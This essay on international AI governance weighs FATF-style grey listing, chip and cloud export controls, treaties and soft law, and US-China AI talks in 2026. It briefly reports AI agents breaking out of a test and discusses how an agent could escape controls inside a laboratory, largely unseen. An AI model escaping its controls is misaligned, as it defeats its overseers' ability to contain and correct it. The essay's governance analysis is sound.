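The AI body would begin with standards for national regulators. These might require Norland to make data centres identify their large customers, and to register every training run above a threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations. Norland would also need a regulator that could inspect and stop a run. The body would have to update its threshold often. Ansari notes that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶.

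Officials from other countries' regulators would then visit Norland, read its laws, and compare the data centre's billing records and electricity use with the official register. If they found two registered runs but enough electricity use for about a dozen, they would rate Norland's supervision as low and give the government a year to improve it.

Norland passes a law during that year but inspects nobody. The body then gets a minister to promise to complete an action plan, and publishes Norland's name on its list. Chip-exporting countries start to require licences for sales to Norland, and cloud companies check customers there more closely. To get off the list, Norland has to show results that are hard to fake. It hires engineers, fines the data centre for concealing a customer and halts a run that lacked safety controls. A visiting team confirms this, and the body removes Norland from the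 list.

The FATF's timetable would be too slow for this. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 20,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days. Norland's customers could complete 25 such runs during a 12-month observation period. An AI body would therefore need an emergency procedure, such as a temporary halt to chip exports while it investigates. But a quick procedure gives the accused country less time to answer and makes it easier for powerful members to use the body against a commercial rival.

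The penalties open to Norland's trading partners differ greatly in speed and strength:

| What others could withhold | Who controls it | When the loss would hurt | Main substitutes | Main leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The US government and a few companies | Over one to three years, as older chips fall behind | Older chips, Chinese chips | Smuggling, renting chips abroad |
| Chip-making equipment | The Dutch, Japanese and US governments and a few manufacturers | Over several years, sooner for spare parts | Older machines, Chinese machines | Resale, hiring experienced engineers |
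| Cloud computing | Mostly large American and Chinese companies | Within days | Local data centres, other providers | False identities, splitting work between providers |
| Leading models | A handful of developers | Within days | Open-weight models | Resellers, distillation |
| Sales to large markets | The EU, the United States and other large importers | Within months | Smaller markets | False statements of origin |

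### Advanced chips

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them. American export law covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can restrict most of the world's supply.

That government has changed its policy several times. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. Industry and American allies protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the treatment of China. Officials would judge applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there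 case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

Ten months later the agency tightened controls elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the White House. The agency also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, more licence requirements and a lower status in the American export system. The National Security Council and the Treasury, which also represents the United States at the FATF, wrote the rule, according to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

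This list is the nearest thing to a grey list for AI, but it has a different purpose. Malaysia is on it because chips may pass through the country to China, and better supervision of AI developers wouldn't necessarily get Malaysia removed. A single government also decides which countries are listed. Buyers with an American parent company don't need the new licence if the seller meets reporting requirements, so American cloud companies can keep expanding in the five countries.

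A chip ban takes effect slowly because the chips already in a country keep working. Norland's data centre would lose customers gradually as competitors elsewhere installed faster chips. Training would also need fewer chips over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that needs 20,000 chips today would need 2,000 in two years and 200 in four. Withholding chips can therefore keep a country behind the frontier, but not stop it for long from reaching today's most dangerous capabilities.

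Chips can also be smuggled. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little of the trade is visible. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China.

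Chinese chips are the main substitute for American ones. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that the two companies are set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. In Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expect Chinese designs to leave very little of that market to Nvidia and its American rival AMD. But a country like Norland would need China to have chips to spare, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits production. AI chips need this memory to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. No Chinese manufacturer yet makes it in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, although Huawei is shipping its own without naming the source. If Chinese factories learn to make it in volume, an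 American refusal to sell chips will matter much less to third countries.

### Chip-making equipment

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. A threat to withhold these machines would have no effect on Norland or most other countries, because they have no factories that could use them.

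Equipment controls would support the other penalties by slowing the rise of an alternative chip supplier. They would also hurt a chip-making country sooner than a ban on new machines alone would, because existing machines need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers.

The controls delay China's progress in chipmaking, but nobody knows by how much. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made using older machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

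Engineers have proposed chips that count their own operations, which would let inspectors check a developer's claims without trusting a cloud company. Ansari cites an estimate that these chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would become common between 2032 and 2034. Governments can require such features most easily while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this period may end around then.

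### Cloud computing

Many AI developers rent computing power instead of buying chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose giving cloud companies duties similar to those of banks. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify customers' identities and claims, and cut off those who break the rules.

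Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies could do much of this with information they mostly already have. Billing and technical data should indicate whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power the training has used. But without access to the customer's code and data, the company can't tell what the model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A bank has a similar problem when it can see a payment but not the goods being paid for.

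Losing cloud services does immediate harm. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it, though India had not. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case resembles de-risking in that a private supplier withdrew from a customer abroad because of a political risk at home.

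Until recently, renting computing power was also a way around the chip controls. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes concern that China and other countries could use Nvidia's chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. The November rule therefore requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any country if the seller knows it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or may face export restrictions.

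Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the limit. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. The limit would therefore slow the training of models above the EU's threshold without affecting most ordinary business customers. An AI body could use a similar cut-off for countries on its list.

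Cloud controls are easier to avoid than bank controls, because a developer that owns its chips needs no cloud company, while a very large payment is hard to make without a bank. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some leading developers run their own data centres, and would apply the duties to them too. But a company is unlikely to check itself well, so a regulator would have to check it.

Customers can also disguise what they do. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when customers weren't trying to hide it, but that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who were. A developer refused by one cloud company can divide its work among several, or rent through an anonymous shell company.

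### Access to leading models

The companies that develop the most capable models can stop serving a country within days. In July 2024, for example, OpenAI began blocking developers in China from connecting to its models. Chinese companies immediately offered to help those customers switch.

Norland's businesses would have similar options. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer can't revoke it. The best of these models are Chinese and lag some months behind the leading closed ones. A hospital in Norland that lost access to an American model could install one of them and might notice little difference in routine work. A company competing at the frontier of software or drug design would care more about the lag.

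Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, narrows the gap further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. An outsider can use the same method with any model that answers questions. Many developers prohibit this, but they have to find the offenders among millions of ordinary users. Customers in a listed country could also buy access through a reseller elsewhere. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that widely used models might be difficult to protect from imitation.

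The American Diffusion framework of 2025 included a new export control on the weights of some advanced closed models, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed it. Developers still have strong commercial reasons to keep these weights secret, but a government that wanted to withhold them from listed countries would need a new legal basis.

### Sales to large markets

The EU can already restrict or recall a dangerous model, but it acts against the company that offers the model. Under the design by Trager and colleagues, importers would instead judge the country that supervises the company, and would exclude any goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction.

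That rule would be almost impossible to apply if taken literally. A customs officer can test whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but not whether its designer once consulted a model running in Norland. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced the same difficulty when they considered restricting imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them. They decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible.

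A narrower ban would work better. Large importers could refuse any AI model trained in a listed country after its listing. Norland's data centre earns its money from foreign developers, who would train their next models elsewhere if they could not sell them in Europe or the United States. The government would lose the business within months, long before its chips became outdated, while its farmers and clothing factories could export as before.

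Developers could lie about where they trained a model, and false statements would be hard to disprove without records from data centres. A model for use only inside Norland would also escape the ban. The importing governments would have to meet the trade-law conditions described earlier.

### Would chip and cloud companies behave like banks?

Banks have reason to avoid listed countries, because a small foreign account earns them little compared with the fines they risk at home. Chip companies have the opposite incentive, because an order for one data centre may be worth billions of dollars and the seller seldom faces consequences if the chips end up in the wrong place.

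Suppose a company would earn $700 million in profit from selling $1 billion of chips to a suspicious buyer. The maximum civil fine under the American export law of 2018 is normally twice the value of the sale, which here is $2 billion. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the expected fine is only $200 million. A company that weighed only the profit against the expected fine would make the sale unless it thought the chance of getting caught was above 35 per cent. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion of products without a licence.

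The government can also ban a company from exporting, which its executives would fear far more. But a US ban on Nvidia's exports would damage the American economy and allies' data centres, so Nvidia's executives might not take the threat very seriously.

Legal duties can change these incentives. The November rule requires chip exporters, foreign factories and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. It applies when a seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which in American export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty continues after the first sale, so an owner needs a licence to let customers based in an embargoed country start using a large share of its chips. These duties resemble a bank's, but they cover who uses the chips, not whether anyone supervises the training.

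An AI body could close that gap by grading the suppliers' home governments as well. The United States would then get a worse rating if it didn't punish companies that sold to listed countries without proper checks. FATF reviewers assess bank supervision in much the same way. Legislators could also make chip suppliers that ignored an obvious risk pay for part of the damage from a disaster, though a court would have to decide how much of it to blame on them.

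Some suppliers already have selfish reasons to be careful about whom they supply. AI developers want to stop rivals from distilling their models, which gives them a reason to find out who their customers are. When chips are scarce, a manufacturer loses almost nothing by refusing one buyer, because it can sell to another. This would no longer be true in a glut, when the manufacturer would most want new customers.

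### What exclusion would cost poorer countries

Most poor countries have no data centre capable of training a frontier model, so excluding them would do little for safety, but they could lose a lot. A clinic that uses a model to translate for patients, or a school that uses one because it can't afford enough teachers, would lose the service over rules on training that doesn't happen in its country.

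Small customers would probably lose service first, as they do when banks de-risk. Suppose a cloud company earns $300 a year from a clinic in a listed country and a compliance check costs $500. The company would close the clinic's account but keep serving a data centre that paid it $50 million a year, even though a safety regulator would worry about the data centre, not the clinic.

Trager and colleagues propose that their organisation monitor companies directly for governments that want this, so that small countries would not have to build their own expert regulators. They also want countries without frontier developers to sit on its board. This would improve on the FATF, which gives no vote to most of the countries it judges.

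Ho and colleagues suggest an international partnership that could offer safe AI systems to countries in return for stricter regulation at home. Offering this reward wouldn't hurt patients or pupils. But Ho and colleagues question how much good access alone would do where people lack electricity, internet connections or training, and warn that sharing powerful general-purpose systems could also spread dangerous ones.

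The simplest protection would be to review only countries with large data centres, much as the FATF gives priority to countries with large financial systems. The body could also limit its penalties to computing power on the scale needed for training, and leave ordinary use of AI models alone. The November rule similarly exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

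Narrow penalties are fairer, but they may put less pressure on a government, because fewer businesses would lobby for reform the way businesses in the Philippines did. If the penalties hurt only one foreign-owned data centre with a few hundred employees, Norland's government might let it close and never set up a regulator.

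## Would these penalties restrain the leading AI powers?

These penalties probably wouldn't restrain the leading AI powers by themselves. Market penalties might push a country like Norland to supervise its data centres, but the United States and China control most of the chips, cloud services and models that others would have to withhold to penalise them. Either government might also expect to gain more from a risky lead in AI than it would lose from any likely penalty. A treaty with inspections could solve some of these problems. However, engineers haven't finished the tools for checking compliance, and the two governments have so far agreed to little more than talks and a channel for reporting incidents.

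### Who could shut them out?

An AI body could not cut the United States off from Nvidia's chips, because the US government decides who may buy them. American allies control some things American developers need, such as Taiwan's chip factories, Dutch chip-making machines and South Korean high-bandwidth memory. But any of these countries would badly damage its own industry by refusing American customers, and Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military support.

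Washington already refuses to sell China the best chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, and Chinese companies have ordered few while they try to build their own. These controls penalise China whatever it does, so they give it no reason to behave better. The United States could instead offer to relax them in return for safety inspections. But Bessent calls the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so Washington would be reluctant to give it up.

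García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, argues that neither the United States nor China intends to slow down and that the rest of the world has no part in their talks. She sees mostly domestic constraints on American developers. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, and local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Voters may therefore slow American AI more than foreign governments do. But many of them object to higher electricity bills, so they oppose careful and reckless developers alike.

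### A gain too large to deter

Suppose a government in the simple model set out earlier is certain to be caught, looks two years ahead and would lose 12 a year in reputation and trade. Its expected loss is 12 × 1.71, or about 20.5, which would deter a breach worth 10. But if the government expects to gain 100 from a decisive military or economic lead, it will break the rule unless the penalty is more than 58 a year.

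A government with no time limit would expect to lose 108 by breaching, so it would narrowly choose to comply, but it would breach if the chance of detection fell to 92 per cent. Nobody knows how much a lead in AI is worth. But as with the grey list, governments act on what they believe, and leaders who think AI will decide who dominates the century will not worry much about lost exports.

The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. Money laundering does its damage gradually, so a late penalty can still prevent much of it. No penalty can recover a stolen model that criminals have copied, or undo deaths from a disease designed with a model's help. Governments would be pleased if 95 per cent of banks followed the rules on money laundering. But if 20 AI developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all 20 would comply would be 36 per cent. The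 Chayeses' argument that a treaty can tolerate some violations is much weaker where a single violation could be catastrophic.

Penalties also do little about dangers that a developer doesn't recognise. A government that believes its new model is safe doesn't expect it to cause a disaster, so it doesn't expect to be punished.

### Models that never reach a market

A sales ban only affects models that developers want to sell. A developer can still use its strongest model internally to write software or carry out AI research. Models used internally can also do harm. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test.

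Ansari describes a related loophole, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and distills it into a smaller one that falls below the regulatory threshold. Importing countries would see only the smaller model. Companies' efforts to check one another can also miss unreleased models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, but the plan covered only public ones.

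If the computing power used to train frontier models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold over the FATF's six-year evaluation cycle. An AI body could visit more often, but its inspectors would still judge procedures developers wrote for earlier models.

### The case for a treaty

Since a late penalty can't undo severe harm, some researchers want binding rules that take effect before a developer finishes a dangerous model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". It would apply once a model's training exceeded a set amount of computing power, and would cover military as well as civilian models. They think it could work only if the United States and China both joined. Its main duties would be:

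- AI safety institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings.
- Auditors check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
- Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing power they use.
- Governments track chip sales, look for undeclared data centres and accept inspections.
- If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments ensure that its development pauses.

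Scholefield and her co-authors review earlier proposals for the threshold, which range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, but leave the choice to the institutes. Norland's 20,000 chips would pass the lowest threshold in about two minutes and the highest in about 15 days. The treaty could therefore cover a handful of companies or thousands of university projects, depending on which threshold the institutes choose.

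A treaty might restrain the two powers through reciprocity, without punishment by a third country. Each would hold back only as long as it could see the other doing so. Suppose the gain of 100 builds up evenly over ten months of secret work. If inspectors discover the work after one month, and the rival's response wipes out any further gain, the cheating country gains only 10, less than the penalty of 20.5. Fast detection therefore deters cheating partly by making it less profitable. But the rival responds by resuming its own dangerous work, so enforcing the treaty this way could restart the race it was meant to prevent.

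The proposal also doesn't specify who would decide whether a model is too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to examine only its own country's models in depth, so China and the United States would have to accept each other's results. When they wrote, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The British institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe.

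Inconclusive results would be especially awkward because the proposed treaty sets conflicting standards. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the treaty calls for a pause only if they determine that the model does pose one. An American institute that was unsure about an American model could let the work continue, and China would have no agreed standard to cite when it objected.

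### What inspectors could verify

Ansari assesses 20 hardware-based ways to govern AI and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are generally the least developed. Six of them show the range:

| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres | Inspectors examine equipment and records | Available now | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Monitoring power and heat | Meters and infrared images reveal large computing sites | Available now for rough estimates | Can't by itself tell AI training from climate simulation |
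| Locating chips | Servers time a chip's reply to a coded message | Near term | A rival might build equipment to fake the reply |
| Counting operations on the chip | A secure component records how much the chip has computed | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proving how a model was trained | The developer saves snapshots, and inspectors repeat parts of the training | Needs research | No secure method that works efficiently at full scale |
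| Joint approval of training | Chips start a large run only after several governments sign | Speculative | No prototype, and no plan for a government that doesn't answer |

The location method relies on the speed of light. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The system could detect that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not what the chip was computing.

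Ansari argues that treaty hardware can be vulnerable to tampering, as long as tampering leaves evidence. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter a few chips but would struggle to alter thousands one by one. The bigger danger is a hidden weakness built into every chip at the factory. China and the United States would each have good reason to fear this in the other's chips.

Some designs would also let an outside authority switch chips off. That would make a pause much easier to enforce, but few countries would let a foreign government disable their data centres. Ansari mentions proposals to require approval from several governments, although nobody has designed such a system in detail.

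A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on visits, electricity data and chip records. These could expose a huge undeclared data centre, but they are much less useful for checking what a declared one is doing. They may also become less useful over time. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, communicating at ordinary internet speeds. These models are much smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep pace as frontier models grow.

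### The case for soft law

Supporters of soft law first argue that it is faster than a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who consider an AI treaty infeasible in the near future because of geopolitical rivalry and because treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. A group like the FATF can adopt or revise a standard at one of its regular meetings.

Binding rules can also come quickly after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. By September governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it took effect in October. Treaty supporters would rather not wait for a comparable AI disaster, but Scholefield and her co-authors concede that the public may respond only to concrete harm.

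Ratification is especially hard in the United States, where 34 senators can block a treaty. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, but the treaty failed because it needed a two-thirds majority. Some agreements can avoid that requirement. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missile launchers by a joint resolution, which needs only simple majorities. At present the first obstacle is the White House. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the two presidents' opposing positions on the day they met in November.

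A better argument for soft law is that the science keeps changing. Training compute became the usual basis for thresholds because larger training runs tended to produce more capable models. But developers can also improve a model by giving it more computing time to answer, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. Ansari quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail".

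Treaty supporters reply that negotiators can make the duties permanent and leave the numbers adjustable, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. One draft treaty calls for a meeting at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Governments could hardly negotiate that often, so technical experts would have to make the changes. The treaty would need rules to stop those experts from quietly weakening it under pressure from their governments.

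Rules can be harmful as well as outdated. Ansari cites research showing that small models can also be dangerous, and that a threshold low enough to catch them would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. If a treaty set such a threshold and required unanimous consent to change it, one government could block a correction.

On the other hand, rules that are easy to correct are also easy to abandon. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order was binding American law rather than soft law, but neither issuing nor revoking it required Congress.

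Soft law is therefore the better choice for technical standards, such as how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but it is a poor basis for inspections that a state would rather refuse.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

During Trump's visit to China in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Officials had also met on the subject in Geneva in 2024, under Biden. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September the two sides also proposed a system for notifying each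 other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

Xi visited Washington a few days later. The two governments announced further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text uses AI. Yet Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

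The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles might break the first promise but not the second. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Biden and Xi made a narrower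 statement in 2024, affirming that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Most of this is close to {-,-,-} in Abbott and Snidal's shorthand, meaning that it has no legal obligation, little precision and no outside body to interpret it. A government could ignore the guardrails without anyone being able to show it, so its reputation would be largely safe. The contacts may still be useful in a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the September summit produced no formal AI agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

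### How to make the promises checkable

Each promise would need a written text with enough detail for the other side to recognise a breach:

| Promise | What is missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Which incidents count, and how soon to report them | An agreed list, a 24-hour deadline and regular test calls |
| "Minimum guardrails" | The duties themselves | Declared training runs, shared test results and visits to data centres |
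| Human control of military decisions | The meaning of "major" and "involved" | Published military rules, and records of who approved an attack |

In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Because the terms were so specific and both countries had satellites that could detect launches, a failure to give notice would have been obvious.

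AI incidents are harder to notice from abroad than nuclear accidents. A Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, but an AI agent that escapes its controls inside a laboratory may leave no trace outside it. One government's report to another would be easiest to check when an agent attacks somebody else's computers, because the victim can compare the report with what happened. For incidents inside a laboratory, each government would first need the legal power to make developers report them.

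A promise of human control may be the hardest to verify. A drone looks the same whether an officer or a computer chose its target, and a software update can remove the officer's role overnight. Records could help investigators after a disputed attack, but the government that kept them could falsify them. Published rules would at least let each side notice if the other changed its official policy.

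### From soft law to binding rules

Ansari recommends building AI governance in layers, starting with national rules coordinated in the style of the FATF, then adding enforcement between pairs of countries, and finally a multilateral treaty with inspections. Ansari compares this with nuclear arms control, which developed in a less orderly way. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, but the multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the two countries first agreed to limit missiles. Governments don't have to finish one layer before starting the next. Ansari would begin work now on common standards for chip registries, secure hardware and customer checks by cloud companies.

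Starting with soft law would let officials learn which tests and reports are useful before making any compulsory. But soft law doesn't always become binding, and climate negotiators moved the other way, from binding targets in Kyoto to targets that governments choose for themselves in Paris. A nonbinding declaration can also make a treaty seem less urgent. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest a broad framework treaty that lists its future protocols and sets a timetable for negotiating them. The timetable would make delays easier to see, though it couldn't force a government to agree.

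Governments could also make only some duties binding. For example, they could keep safety standards voluntary but require developers to report serious incidents to their own government, which would then have to notify other governments. The definition of an incident would probably need revising less often than a test for dangerous capabilities. Reports would also give regulators evidence for improving the standards. If California's allegations against OpenAI are right, voluntary disclosure reveals only a minority of incidents.

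A reporting duty can disadvantage developers that look hard for problems, because they will have more to report. American aviation regulators reduce this disadvantage by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. AI regulators could do the same for accidents, while punishing developers that conceal them.

Another design would make inspection binding and leave the technical standards flexible. The Chicago Convention on aviation sets lasting duties in the treaty itself, but its council can adopt new technical standards without amending it. A government that doesn't follow a standard must report how its own rules differ. An AI treaty could similarly guarantee inspectors access to large data centres while letting the safety institutes update the tests.

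Binding inspection could cover models that a developer never sells, which voluntary standards and market penalties would mostly miss. But the United States and China have more reason to resist inspection than any other duty, because inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Incident reporting is more likely to become binding first, because it would reveal less and neither country would have to slow its AI development.
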